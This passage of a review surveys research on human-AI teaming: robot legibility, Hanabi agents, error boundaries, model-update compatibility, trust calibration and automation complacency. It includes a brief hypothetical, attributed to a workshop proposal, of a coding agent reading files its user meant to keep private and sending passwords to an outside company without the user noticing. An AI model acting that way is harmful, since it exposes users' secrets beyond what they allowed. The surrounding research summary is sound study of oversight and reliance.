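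Participants then did the job with the real robot. To compare people with the same preference, the researchers looked only at the 20 who wanted to place the next screw while the robot drilled the last one. Those who had swapped roles worked at the same time as the robot for an average of 5.4 seconds, compared with 3.2 in the rating group. They waited for it for an average of 7.2 seconds, compared with 10.2. The paper describes this as a 41% reduction in waiting, but its averages show a 29% reduction. The 41% is how much longer the rating group waited. Some people waited because they were unsure what the robot would do next, and others because it had not learned their preference.

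These are measures of fluency, or how smoothly the partners' actions fit together. The researchers did not compare completion times, which depended largely on the method each person preferred, so it is unknown whether role-swapping saved time. Role-swapping was associated with higher reported trust, 3.8 on a five-point scale compared with 2.8.

Better teaching of the robot could explain much of this. A person who drills the screws shows the robot what to do, while a person who rates its actions can only tell it whether it chose well. The robots in the two groups also used different learning methods, and the role-swapping sessions lasted slightly longer. Researchers could test whether swapping roles improves the person's own understanding by giving every participant a robot that already follows their preferred method and letting only half of the participants practise its job.

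Robots on the same team can also share a model with each other. Gervits, Thurston and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Genuine Robot Teammates*, gave robots a common knowledge base for coordinating their work, and compared teams with and without it in a 3D simulation. A follow-up by Edgar, Aygun and colleagues, *Towards Genuine Robot Teammates*, describes human-robot teams as more effective overall when the robots maintain such models. This may be because robots that know what the others have done can avoid repeating work, which would help the person even if the person and the robots understood each other no better. Edgar and colleagues also tested robots that take the initiative. Such robots may save a person from having to ask for help, but they also give the person more behaviour to anticipate.

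### Motion that reveals a goal

People often have to infer a robot's plan from how it moves. Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa argued in 2013 that two desirable properties of robot motion, predictability and legibility, can conflict. They called motion predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if it lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it early. Their definition of "predictable" is narrower than the usual one in human factors, since legible motion also helps people anticipate what a robot will do.

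Suppose a robot reaches for the left of two cups that stand close together. The predictable motion is a straight line to the cup, but at first this looks almost the same as a reach for the right cup, so a person who wants whichever cup the robot leaves has to wait. If the arm swings out to the left first, the path is longer and less predictable, but the person can tell almost immediately which cup is free.

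The conflict follows from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a goal after someone has observed part of the motion. Imagine that the two cups are equally likely, and that early in a reach the observer expects to see a nearly straight path in 50% of reaches for the left cup and 40% of reaches for the right. Seeing that path makes the left cup only slightly more likely:

*0.50 / (0.50 + 0.40) ≈ 56%*

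Now imagine that the observer expects a wide swing to the left in 5% of reaches for the left cup and 0.5% of reaches for the right:

*0.05 / (0.05 + 0.005) ≈ 91%*

The swing is a tenth as likely as the straight path when the robot is reaching for the left cup, so it is less predictable in Dragan's sense. But it is more legible, because it is much rarer when the robot is reaching for the right cup.

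In 2015, Dragan and colleagues tested how a robot's motion affects its collaboration with people. The motion was legible, predictable or merely functional, meaning that it reached the goal without hitting anything. Legible motion led to more fluent collaboration than predictable motion, and functional motion could harm coordination. The advantage of legible motion should shrink when the person already knows the goal, for instance because they and the robot follow a fixed sequence. The wide swing of a legible motion then takes extra time and gives the person no new information.

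### Scores and preferences in Hanabi

Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, suggested that legibility is also crucial in the card game Hanabi. Two players work together to build five coloured piles in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 25. Each player sees the other's cards but not their own. A player can use one of a limited number of hints to point out all of the partner's cards of one colour or one number. Experienced players convey more through conventions, such as taking a hint about a single card to mean "play it now".

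A software agent can develop conventions by playing many games with copies of itself, but people will not know them. Siu and colleagues list one learned agent that averaged 24.0 points in Hanabi with a copy of itself and 9.2 with people. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) gives an average of 17 for pairs of people on an online Hanabi site.

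The 2021 experiment used Other-Play, an agent trained to avoid private conventions, and SmartBot, which follows handwritten rules. Twenty-nine adults played three games with each, without knowing which was which. Scores with the two agents did not differ significantly, but the participants strongly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, understood it better and thought it was the better player. One participant scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot, and still gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference rating. Other-Play sometimes failed to act on hints, and one participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

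The nineteen participants who rated themselves as experienced players were particularly critical of Other-Play, while novices rated the two agents about equally. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts normally rely on recognising familiar situations, and that an unpredictable partner makes this knowledge less useful. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) reports a similar tendency in scores, based on few games. Its agents generally worked better with non-experts, while experts did best with other experts. The mental model experts build with human partners may therefore be a handicap with a machine that does not share it.

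The 2021 experiment had 29 people, so it could have missed a moderate difference in scores. Its evidence on predictability is also indirect, because the questions meant to measure it asked whether an agent was "reliable". A player might call a partner unreliable simply because it plays badly.

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports a later, much larger experiment that included better-liked learned agents. Each of 241 people played four games with each of two agents from a pool of eight. Agents trained by a method called off-belief learning received some of the highest teamwork ratings. The simplest of these uses only the information in the game and does not interpret a partner's moves through conventions. People can evidently prefer a learned partner to one with handwritten rules.

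SmartBot and Other-Play received similar teamwork ratings in 2025. The paper presents this as support for the 2021 result, but in 2021 people clearly preferred SmartBot. A less experienced group of players might explain the change, since the novices in 2021 had no clear favourite either.

People's ratings of an agent were only weakly related to the score they achieved with it. The correlation was 0.20 when an agent that played at random was excluded, so scores accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings. People reacted more strongly to plainly wrong moves. They could press a button to mark their partner's last move as questionable, and 43% of the presses that followed a played card were for a card the agent should have known it could not play.

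The agents with more varied actions also tended to get better ratings. This does not mean that people like unpredictable partners, since a partner who discards a card on every turn is easy to predict but of little use. The teamwork rating combined answers about trust, understanding and predictability, so it can't be used to separate liking from predictability. There were also only eight agents, and they differed in many ways at once, so the experiment doesn't show which trait people liked.

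### A partner that can talk

Hanabi restricts communication, but a large language model can discuss a task freely with its partner. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether 40 people could build common ground with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. In each pair, one partner saw a target pattern and told the other, by text, which four of 24 picture pieces to place and where. The person gave the instructions in half of the pairs, and the model did in the other half. In half of the pairs, the instructing partner could also see the other's board.

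In earlier, similar experiments, pairs of people settled on short names for the pieces and became more efficient with practice. Pairs made up of a person and GPT-4.1 did not become more accurate over four puzzles, and their shared vocabulary stayed small. The model kept using long descriptions such as "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern". One person told it to rotate a piece and then had to make the same correction in the next puzzle. Often the person adapted to the model, and some people adopted the identification numbers it used for the pieces.

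Pairs completed significantly more puzzles correctly when the instructing partner could see the board. People giving instructions also used fewer words over time, but only when they could see it. Observability therefore improved joint performance, even though there was little sign that the partners were developing a shared mental model. Poelitz and colleagues limit their findings to GPT-4.1, and newer models may keep track of corrections better.

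### Teammates or tools?

Researchers disagree about whether to call machines teammates. Klein and colleagues kept the word because thinking about teamwork might help designers avoid surprises. Charles Billings and David Woods stressed that people and machines are not equally able to coordinate, so people do most of the coordinating. The two positions are compatible, because designers have more reason to study coordination if machines are bad at it.

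Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass objected more strongly in 2007, arguing that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, so people may find them untrustworthy and reject them as teammates. The experts' reaction to Other-Play fits this prediction, but the ratings of the off-belief agents fit it less well, because those agents had no sense of self either. For a narrow task, it may be enough that a machine's actions make sense to its partner.

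The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman wants designers to describe AI systems as powerful tools rather than teammates. Tong (2026) explains in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* that Shneiderman expects this to keep people in control and make it clear who is responsible. He also argues that more automation need not mean less control. A digital camera, for example, measures the light and steadies the image automatically, but the photographer still decides what picture to take.

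This is largely an argument for directability, which Klein and colleagues also wanted. The practical disagreement is over how much initiative a machine should take. A machine that took a full part in joint activity might question an instruction or propose a different goal, but someone who thinks of the machine as a tool will want it to leave such decisions to the person.

Calling a machine a "teammate" or a "tool" could also affect how much effort people make to be understood. Poelitz and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Corti and Gillespie in which people were less likely to repair misunderstandings when they believed their partner was an AI rather than a human. If "teammate" encourages people to explain themselves again, it may improve joint performance, but it could also lead them to expect abilities the machine doesn't have. Corti and Gillespie compared a human with an AI, so their study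 doesn't show whether calling the same AI a teammate or a tool would make a difference.

Definitions of a team do not settle the dispute. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) counts earlier experiments on automation as research on teams because the person and the automation depended on each other to achieve common goals. An ordinary autopilot could meet that standard. Gal and Grosz (2022), in *Multi-Agent Systems*, also treat a shared overall goal as essential to collaboration. In their view, a self-driving car and the pedestrians around it are not a team, although the pedestrians still need to predict what the car will do.

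Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, reviewed 53 experimental papers and found five broad types of team. They argue that existing definitions do not make clear when an AI system stops being a tool and becomes a teammate. Their examples include a person and an AI system checking faces at a building entrance, and two people and an AI system taking reconnaissance photographs from the air. They question whether findings transfer between teams as different as these. Role-swapping, for instance, might help a person learn a robot's drilling sequence but be of little use with a face-recognition system. The person may already be able to check faces and still not know which ones the system will get wrong.

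## Can people learn where an AI system will fail?

People can learn where an AI system will fail if its failures follow a simple rule and they soon find out whether each answer was right. Both conditions may be missing for a guard who uses a face-recognition system at a building entrance. She decides, face by face, whether to accept the system's match. Knowing that it fails on, say, people wearing glasses in dim light helps her more than knowing its overall accuracy. Researchers call the line between the cases an AI system gets right and those it gets wrong its error boundary. Players in the missile game could allow for a biased agent's errors in much the same way on every shot, but the guard has to know which faces to judge herself.

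Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, proposed that two properties of an error boundary affect how easily people learn it. Parsimony is how simply someone can describe the boundary. Stochasticity is how much errors and correct answers mix on either side of it. Suppose a system that predicts which patients will return to hospital is wrong about every young patient with low blood pressure and right about everyone else. Its boundary is parsimonious and not stochastic. If the system were wrong about only 90% of those patients, the boundary would be slightly stochastic.

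The boundary between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong can also look noisier to the user than it is. The system may use test results that the doctor never sees, so it may be right about one patient and wrong about another who looks the same to her. Pilots of the 737 MAX had a similar problem with the switch under the floor. It followed a fixed rule, but depended on something they could not see.

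### Learning when to trust Marvin

Bansal and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to play an assembly-line game. An AI adviser called Marvin classified each object as defective or not. The researchers generated the correct answers at random, so nobody could learn to do the task unaided. Workers could learn only which kinds of object Marvin got wrong, using visible features such as shape, colour and size.

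For each object, a worker could accept Marvin's answer, which earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong. Or the worker could press a button that computed the correct answer but earned nothing. If Marvin is right 80% of the time, a worker who always accepts will on average break even:

*0.80 × 4 − 0.20 × 16 = 0*

One worker's record shows how slowly a person can learn even a simple rule. Marvin failed on all small circles. After losing money on a small red circle, the worker stopped accepting Marvin's answers for small red circles but kept accepting them for small blue ones. After several losses she learned to override Marvin on the blue ones too, but then she wrongly accepted its answer on a red one. She didn't treat all small circles alike until she had seen about 45 objects.

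Workers earned more when Marvin failed on one combination of features, such as red squares, than when it failed on two, such as red squares and small circles. They earned less when the objects had more visible features, which gave them more possible rules to consider. Shorter rules did not always lead to higher scores, however. Adding a condition to a single combination, for example changing "red squares" to "small red squares", raised scores. Bansal and colleagues suggest this is because the errors become more specific.

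The researchers then made the boundary stochastic. When Marvin failed on 70% or 85% of the objects inside the boundary and on none outside it, workers still improved, and the share who made the best choice eventually reached 100%. When Marvin failed on 85% of the objects inside and 15% of those outside it, the share stayed close to 50%.

Part of that last result may come from the payments. When Marvin never fails outside the boundary, accepting its answer there earns 4 cents every time. With 15% errors, it earns an average of only 1 cent:

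*0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1*

A worker who had found the boundary would still have lost 16 cents on about one in seven of the objects outside it, and would have gained very little overall. The experiment therefore can't distinguish workers who failed to learn the boundary from those who saw little point in acting on it.

Each condition had 25 workers, and the researchers discarded the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude people who were not trying. Some of those people may have tried and failed to learn the rule, which would make learning look easier than it was. Evidence on this question is still thin. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) reports that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI errors.

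### When a more accurate model makes the team worse

When a developer updates a system, what people have learned about its error boundary can become wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical doctor who has spent a year with a system that predicts readmissions with 95% accuracy. She has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients, so she has stopped checking its predictions for them. The developer then replaces it with a system that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients.

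To measure this risk, they defined the compatibility of an update as the share of cases the old model got right that the new model also gets right:

*compatibility = cases both models get right / cases the old model gets right*

Suppose the old model is right on 80 cases out of 100 and the new one on 90, with 72 cases in common:

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
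| Old model right | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Old model wrong | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Compatibility is 72/80, or 0.90. The update halved the number of errors, but eight of the updated model's ten errors are new and occur in cases where a user could have learned to trust the old model.

A compatibility score of 0.90 is what we would expect if the two models' errors were independent, because a new model that is right 90% of the time would then be right on 90% of the old model's successes. The lowest possible score here is 0.875, because two models with these accuracies must both be right on at least 70 cases. A compatibility score therefore means little unless it is compared with the new model's accuracy.

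Bansal and colleagues tested the effect of updates in the Marvin game. Workers judged 150 objects, and after the first 75 the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Some workers got a compatible update, in which a Marvin that had failed on blue squares, for example, now failed only on small blue squares. For others, Marvin began to fail on objects it used to get right. The compatible update improved the team's score. Teams with the incompatible update scored lower than teams whose Marvin had not improved, because workers had to relearn where Marvin failed.

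The payments made this outcome likely. A worker who knew the boundary perfectly would earn an average of 3.2 cents per object before the update and 3.4 cents after it. Over the remaining 75 objects, the improvement is worth 15 cents, less than the 16 cents that a single wrongly accepted answer costs. The experiment shows that a more accurate model can hurt the team, but it doesn't show how often this would happen. With milder penalties or a longer period after the update, the team might have earned more with the better model.

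Ordinary training does not make updates compatible. The researchers trained classifiers to predict reoffending, loan default and death in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger training set improved performance in all six pairs of classifiers, but compatibility, the share of the old classifier's correct answers that the new one also got right, ranged from 0.76 down to 0.40. The researchers measured performance by how well a classifier ranks cases by risk, which can improve while the share of correct answers falls. At a compatibility of 0.40, the new classifier is wrong on 60% of the cases the old one got right, so it can be right more often overall only if the old one was right on less than 62.5% of cases. This update may therefore not have increased the share of correct answers, which is what matters to someone accepting or rejecting individual answers.

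A developer can make updates more compatible by adding a penalty for new errors during training:

*total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (ordinary loss on cases the old model got right)*

With λ = 1, every case the old model got right counts double. In the tests, a moderate penalty made the updates more compatible with little loss in performance, but raising compatibility further reduced performance more. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) explains that a large penalty forces the new model to make predictions similar to the old model's. The researchers did not test these classifiers with people, so we don't know how much compatibility a doctor or a lender would need.

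### Predicting a social media feed

A boundary made of red squares is far simpler than the behaviour of most AI systems. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, argue that a system can be complicated inside and still be easy to predict. On their theory, people can predict an algorithm if and only if it meets three conditions:

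- **Available:** the concept behind the algorithm comes readily to mind.
- **Compact:** people can think of the concept as a single unit.
- **Aligned:** the algorithm applies the concept as people would.

The researchers recruited 1,250 people and assigned each to one of 25 algorithms for ranking political posts from Twitter/X. Participants saw a feed ranked by their algorithm, but no description of how it worked. They practised predicting which of two new posts it would rank higher, learning after each prediction whether they were right. They then took a test without feedback, on which random guessing would score 50% on average.

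On average, participants were right 85% of the time for the five algorithms that met all three conditions, and 54% for the other twenty. The hardest of the five to predict averaged 79.6%, while the easiest of the twenty averaged 61.6%. Two of the five used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to rate how factual or how well written a post was. Participants did poorly with an algorithm that only counted first-person pronouns, because few people thought to look for them.

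Some of the unpredictable algorithms resembled machines with modes. One ranked posts with more than the median number of likes by writing quality, and the rest by the reverse of writing quality. Each half of the rule uses a familiar concept, but participants' average accuracy was no better than about 60%. Pilots face the same kind of rule when they must remember that the autothrottle behaves differently above and below 64 knots, but they have been trained.

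The claim that the three conditions are sufficient is close to true by definition. If people recognise the concept, can hold it in mind, and apply it as the algorithm does, their predictions have to match its output. Popowski and colleagues say that the result follows "by construction". The experiment does show that researchers could sort algorithms by these conditions and find a large gap between the groups. But they chose algorithms that clearly met or clearly failed each condition, which would tend to widen the gap. Many real algorithms would fall in between.

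The claim that all three conditions are necessary is easier to challenge. Someone told to count first-person pronouns should be able to predict the pronoun algorithm at once, even if they would never have thought of it themselves. So availability is necessary for discovering a rule unaided in a 20-minute study, but a sentence of instruction might replace it. An expert may also find a rule compact when a beginner does not.

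People can also predict well without knowing the rule. About 8% of participants were right at least 80% of the time with a mental model that had little or nothing to do with the algorithm. One of them ranked shorter posts higher and was right 87% of the time, although the algorithm used a ratio of likes, retweets and views. Even for the predictable algorithms, only about half the participants had largely or fully identified the rule. (The paper gives 61%, but its count is 125 people out of roughly 250.) Those who relied on a related feature succeeded because it was correlated in these posts with the feature the algorithm used, so their predictions could fail without warning if that correlation changed.

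Participants who found the exact rule were right 97.5% of the time, so finding it was much harder than applying it. Participants in general tended to look for familiar features. When the algorithm ignored likes, views and similar measures of engagement, 44% still thought it used them.

These results from feed ranking are hard to transfer to operating a machine. The participants never had to act on a prediction or deal with the consequences of a wrong one. The algorithm stayed the same throughout, and the test left out close calls by comparing posts that the algorithm had ranked far apart.

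The largest difference is between predicting what a system will do and predicting when it will be wrong. If a classifier tells cats from dogs with 98% accuracy, a person who assumes it is always right will predict 98% of its answers but none of its errors. The errors occur where the system departs from the concept people use to predict it. Popowski and colleagues accept that predicting errors is a separate task and that their theory would need extending to cover it. Their experiment supports the idea that people can anticipate a complex system's usual behaviour, but someone who has to catch its mistakes must also predict when they will happen.

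### Generalising from one task to another

A language model can do so many tasks, from writing contracts to solving equations, that people can't test it on all of them before deciding when to rely on it. They have to generalise from a few examples. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues asked how people use what they have seen a language model get right or wrong to judge where else it will succeed. These judgements are difficult because language models can fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at tasks people find hard, a pattern researchers call the jagged frontier.

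Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested how people react to this pattern. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. The tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success.

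The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. It was 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, but this difference was not statistically significant. The researchers had expected errors on easy diagrams to reduce bids more, because such errors would make the tool seem less predictable.

The average bid does not show whether participants learned where the tool failed. Someone who noticed that it failed on simple diagrams should bid less for those and more for complex ones, which could leave the average unchanged. Anthis and colleagues suggest that how clearly people can see the pattern of failures may be what matters, whether or not it resembles a human one. A calculator is nothing like a person, but people know what it can do and rely on it without hesitation.

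The bids also fell by less than the expected winnings. A chance to win 50 cents is worth 45 cents on average if the tool succeeds nine times in ten, and 25 cents if it succeeds five times in ten. That is a difference of 20 cents, but bids fell by only 6 cents. Participants may have been cautious with their money or doubted their ability to write the descriptions, so this only weakly suggests that they underused the evidence.

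Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, measured people's beliefs about an AI system's accuracy more directly. In their experiment, 240 people worked with what appeared to be one AI system on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The researchers scripted the answers so that the system had a fixed accuracy on each task. People adjusted their estimates of its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes.

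For example, someone might start out trusting a system as if they had already seen it get eight out of ten answers right. If it then gets five of the next ten right, the combined record is 13 out of 20, so their estimate of its accuracy should fall from 80% to 65%. A person who updates half as much as they should would still estimate 72.5%.

Beliefs also carried over between tasks. If a person's estimate at the end of one task was 10 points higher, their starting estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Some carry-over seems sensible, because a system that is good at one task may well be better than average at another, although Biswas and colleagues argue that rational users would reset their beliefs for each new task. But people also update slowly, so a user who has seen a system correct grammar well may trust its travel plans for longer than their quality justifies.

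Experienced people with quick feedback can do better. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran two trivia tournaments in which 23 skilled players, in nine teams, chose partners from 16 AI agents. The agents ran on language models from 2024 and 2025 and answered between 30% and 80% of the questions correctly. In one part of each game, an agent could answer without asking its human teammates, and a wrong answer shut the whole team out of that question. Teams could mute an agent in this part for the rest of the game. One team did so immediately after an agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence, instead of the correct answer, Christ, to a clue about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat.

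Teams muted agents less when the agents had recently done well, and up to 30% more on subjects that were difficult for agents, such as music and spatial reasoning. Gor and colleagues estimate that muting raised the scores of eight of the nine teams. Overall, these teams captured 79% of the gain they could have made by knowing in advance how every agent would answer. They had learned a rough version of the error boundary, by agent and subject, and could act on it with a simple control.

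Their timing was less good. Only 9% of muting decisions came at the best moment, and 73% came later, after an agent might already have cost the team points. (The paper also says that teams muted 3.4 questions too early on average, which does not fit these shares.)

In another part of the game, teams gave an answer, saw suggestions from two agents, and then settled on a final answer. The share of wrong final answers fell from 28% to 18% over the rounds, though some of this improvement may have come from practice at the game itself. When one agent backed a team's wrong answer and the other suggested the correct one, the team failed to switch to the correct answer 64.5% of the time. Players would have had to know where the agents' errors overlapped with their own to tell when agreement was good evidence that an answer was right.

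Trivia players hear the correct answer within seconds, but someone who gives an AI agent a longer job may never get such clear feedback. *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2027), a workshop proposal, gives the example of a programmer who lists private files in a ".gitignore" file. The list tells version-control software to leave those files out of the shared project, and the programmer assumes that it also stops a coding agent from reading them. If that assumption is wrong, the agent may complete the task correctly but send passwords to an outside company, and the programmer will see nothing that reveals the mistake.

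## Why do people misjudge automation that usually works?

People misjudge automation that usually works partly because they check it less after it has run for a while without trouble, so they miss failures they could easily have seen. Some people look straight at a problem and do nothing because they expect the machine to deal with it. In most experiments on this subject, participants had the evidence in front of them, on a gauge or on the road ahead, unlike the programmer with the ".gitignore" file.

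### Watching gauges while doing something else

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, gave 24 adults three simultaneous tasks in a simple flight simulation. Participants used a joystick to keep a target centred and pumped fuel between tanks to keep the main tanks at a set level. They also had to watch four temperature and pressure gauges for faults, but a computer did most of this. Sixteen faults occurred at unpredictable times in each ten-minute block. When the computer detected a fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected it in four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the gauge and press a key.

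For one group, the computer's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block for half of this group, and nine for the other half. For a second group, the number it caught alternated between 14 and nine from block to block. Everyone completed twelve blocks, and the researchers switched off the computer's monitoring for the last two.

The constant-reliability and variable-reliability groups did not differ significantly in the first block. After about 20 minutes, however, the constant-reliability group was detecting far fewer of the computer's failures, according to Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), who published what appears to be the same experiment. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey gave the average detection rates as 33% with constant reliability and 82% with variable reliability. When the computer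 stopped monitoring altogether, the constant-reliability group improved but still did worse than the other group.

The researchers also tested people who had only the gauges to watch. They detected failures very efficiently, whatever the pattern of reliability. So the faults were easy enough to see, and people with other tasks missed them because their attention was divided.

Parasuraman and colleagues explained the difference between the groups with an idea from the psychologist Ellen Langer. People may form a view of a device when they first use it, and stop revising that view if the device keeps behaving the same way. The results fit this explanation, but the experiment did not test it directly. Within the constant group, people whose computer missed seven faults in every block did no better than those whose computer missed two, which does not fit well with the simpler idea that people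 relax because a machine is good. These subgroups were small, though, so the experiment could have missed a difference.

Constant reliability made the computer's failure rate predictable, but not its individual failures. People watching the gauges could learn how often the computer failed, which gave them a reason to relax, but not when they needed to look. They also had nothing to correct for, whereas people in the missile game could correct for the agents' biases.

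The pattern of reliability also affected joint performance. If *r* is the share of faults the computer catches and *d* is the share of its misses that the person catches, then together they handle:

*r + (1 − r) × d*

At the average detection rates, a computer that always caught 87.5% of the faults would, together with its user, handle about 92%. The alternating computer caught only 72% on average, but it and its user would handle about 95%. A computer that always caught 56% would reach only 71% with its user. The figures for the constant computers assume that the 33% detection rate applied equally to both halves of the constant group. The benefit came from variation in reliability, which kept people checking, rather than from low reliability.

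### One failure in a whole session

Even the better computer in that experiment failed twice every ten minutes, which would be intolerable in an aircraft. In 1996, Robert Molloy and Parasuraman tested what happens when automation fails only once, either early or late in a 30-minute session. Among participants who also had other tasks, only about half noticed an early failure, and fewer noticed a late one. Most people noticed the same fault when they monitored the gauges without automation.

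Cyrus Foroughi and colleagues later used automation that was closer to perfect. Sibley, Devlin and colleagues published the data in *Near-Perfect Automation* (2021), and the journal article appeared in print in 2023. Seventy-three people spent 40 minutes supervising three automated searches. The automation made two errors: one missed target and one false alarm. Only 34% of participants noticed the miss, while 67% noticed the false alarm. An alarm draws people's attention to the display, where they can see that it is wrong, whereas a missed target looks the same as a period with no target.

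Trust fell among people who noticed the errors and rose among those who did not. Both responses were reasonable given what each person had seen, since to someone who overlooked a failure, the machine seemed to work perfectly for 40 minutes. But inattention can sustain itself this way, because the people who check least see the fewest failures and so become more confident that they don't need to check.

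The people who caught the errors had looked longer at the display where the errors occurred and returned to it more often. Sibley and colleagues therefore recommend measuring each operator's state during the task and giving help when that person needs it. The experiment does not show that such help would work. It also had only one miss and one false alarm, so an attentive person is hard to distinguish from one who happened to glance at the right display.

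### When checking less is the right choice

An operator who misses an automation failure was not necessarily careless. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that researchers were too quick to call operators complacent. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on safety investigations, quotes their objection that calling operators complacent blames them for what may be a design fault. They also argued that operators can check too much, because checking takes time from other work. Researchers therefore need to work out how much checking would be best before they can say that an operator checks too little.

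Suppose that a check costs 1 unit of effort, a missed failure costs 500, and a check always catches a failure. The average saving from one check is:

*chance of failure × cost of a missed failure*

Suppose a check uses 1 unit of resources and a missed failure wastes 500. If the automation fails once in 100 uses, a check saves 5 units on average, so it is well worth making. If the automation fails once in 1,000 uses, a check saves only 0.5 units on average and is not worth making. The break-even point is one failure in 500 uses. An operator who stops checking the first machine is therefore complacent, but one who stops checking the second is not, even though she will eventually miss a failure.

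A check that catches only half of the failures halves the saving, and the break-even point becomes 1 in 250. Feedback that is hard to interpret can therefore make it sensible to check less often, which supports Moray and Inagaki's point about design.

Operators who check at the best rate can still miss many failures. In the gauge experiment, each fault lasted ten seconds. If a brief look always reveals a fault, a person who looks every 30 seconds will catch about a third of them, and a person who looks every 12 seconds will catch about five-sixths. The two groups' detection rates were close to these. But the rates don't show which group chose the better interval, because the researchers had not specified how bad a missed fault was compared with an extra look.

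The instructions also complicate the matter. Parasuraman and colleagues told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel because the computer would monitor the gauges. They added that the computer was not completely reliable and that participants must catch whatever it missed. Someone who seldom looked at the gauges was therefore following the first instruction but neglecting the second.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tried to supply the missing standard. It calculates the loss from different ways of dividing attention in this kind of simulation, and finds that the best way should be the same however reliable the automation is. Applied to earlier data, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently, as the complacency account predicts. But their monitoring became more efficient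 over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it less efficient. In the simple calculation above, the best rate of checking depends on reliability, so how an operator is judged can depend on how the analyst defines the losses.

Some people in the gauge experiment still appear to have checked too little. The group that caught more failures did no worse with the joystick or the fuel, so the other group gained nothing measurable by checking less. They may have saved effort that the scores did not capture, but the results give little support to the defence that they were protecting more important work.

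An operator also cannot easily find out how often a machine fails. If it fails once in 100 uses, more than a third of operators will see no failure in their first 100. They should keep checking, but their experience gives them no obvious reason to. An operator would need about 1,500 uses in a row without a failure to rule out a failure chance of 1 in 500 with 95% confidence. She would also have to be sure of noticing any failure, and most participants in Foroughi's experiment missed one of the two failures.

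The person who checks the automation may not suffer all the harm from a missed failure. A driver feels the tedium of supervising the car on every trip, while a collision may injure someone else. An operator may therefore rationally check less than would be best for everyone.

### More automation, and what happens when it fails

Designers can also choose how much of a job to automate. In 2000, Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens described these choices by dividing a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A car approaching an obstacle might measure the distance, calculate when it will hit, decide to brake, and apply the brakes. A designer can automate each stage to a different level.

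The scale for choosing and carrying out actions has ten levels. At the lowest level, the person does everything. In the middle, the computer suggests one action and carries it out if the person approves. One level higher, it acts unless the person objects within a limited time. At the highest level, it decides and acts without regard to the person. The degree of automation increases when automation takes over a later stage or reaches a higher level within a stage.

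Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis on how the degree of automation affects people. In routine operation, more automation improved performance and, less consistently, reduced workload. When the automation failed, people who had been using more of it tended to do worse, and they understood the situation less well. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The losses were most likely once automation went beyond analysing information to choosing what to do.

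A boundary at that point has a plausible explanation. When a system displays the distance to an obstacle, the driver still has to decide whether to brake, so she must keep thinking about the obstacle. If the system makes that decision, she no longer has a reason to think about it, and if the system then fails, she has only a few seconds to understand the situation and choose an action.

The meta-analysis doesn't imply that less automation is better overall, because whether the routine gains outweigh the losses depends on how often the automation fails and how serious each failure is. The meta-analysis also summarised results mainly by whether they were statistically significant, which indicates the direction of an effect better than its size.

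Short periods of automation may do little harm to manual performance. In another experiment reported by Parasuraman and colleagues in 1992, people did one of the three flight-simulation tasks by hand for ten minutes, left it to the computer for ten, and then took it back. They repeated this cycle four times and showed no lasting loss of performance when they resumed the task. But each group had only six people, and ten minutes without practice is far shorter than the months of disuse that worried Bainbridge.

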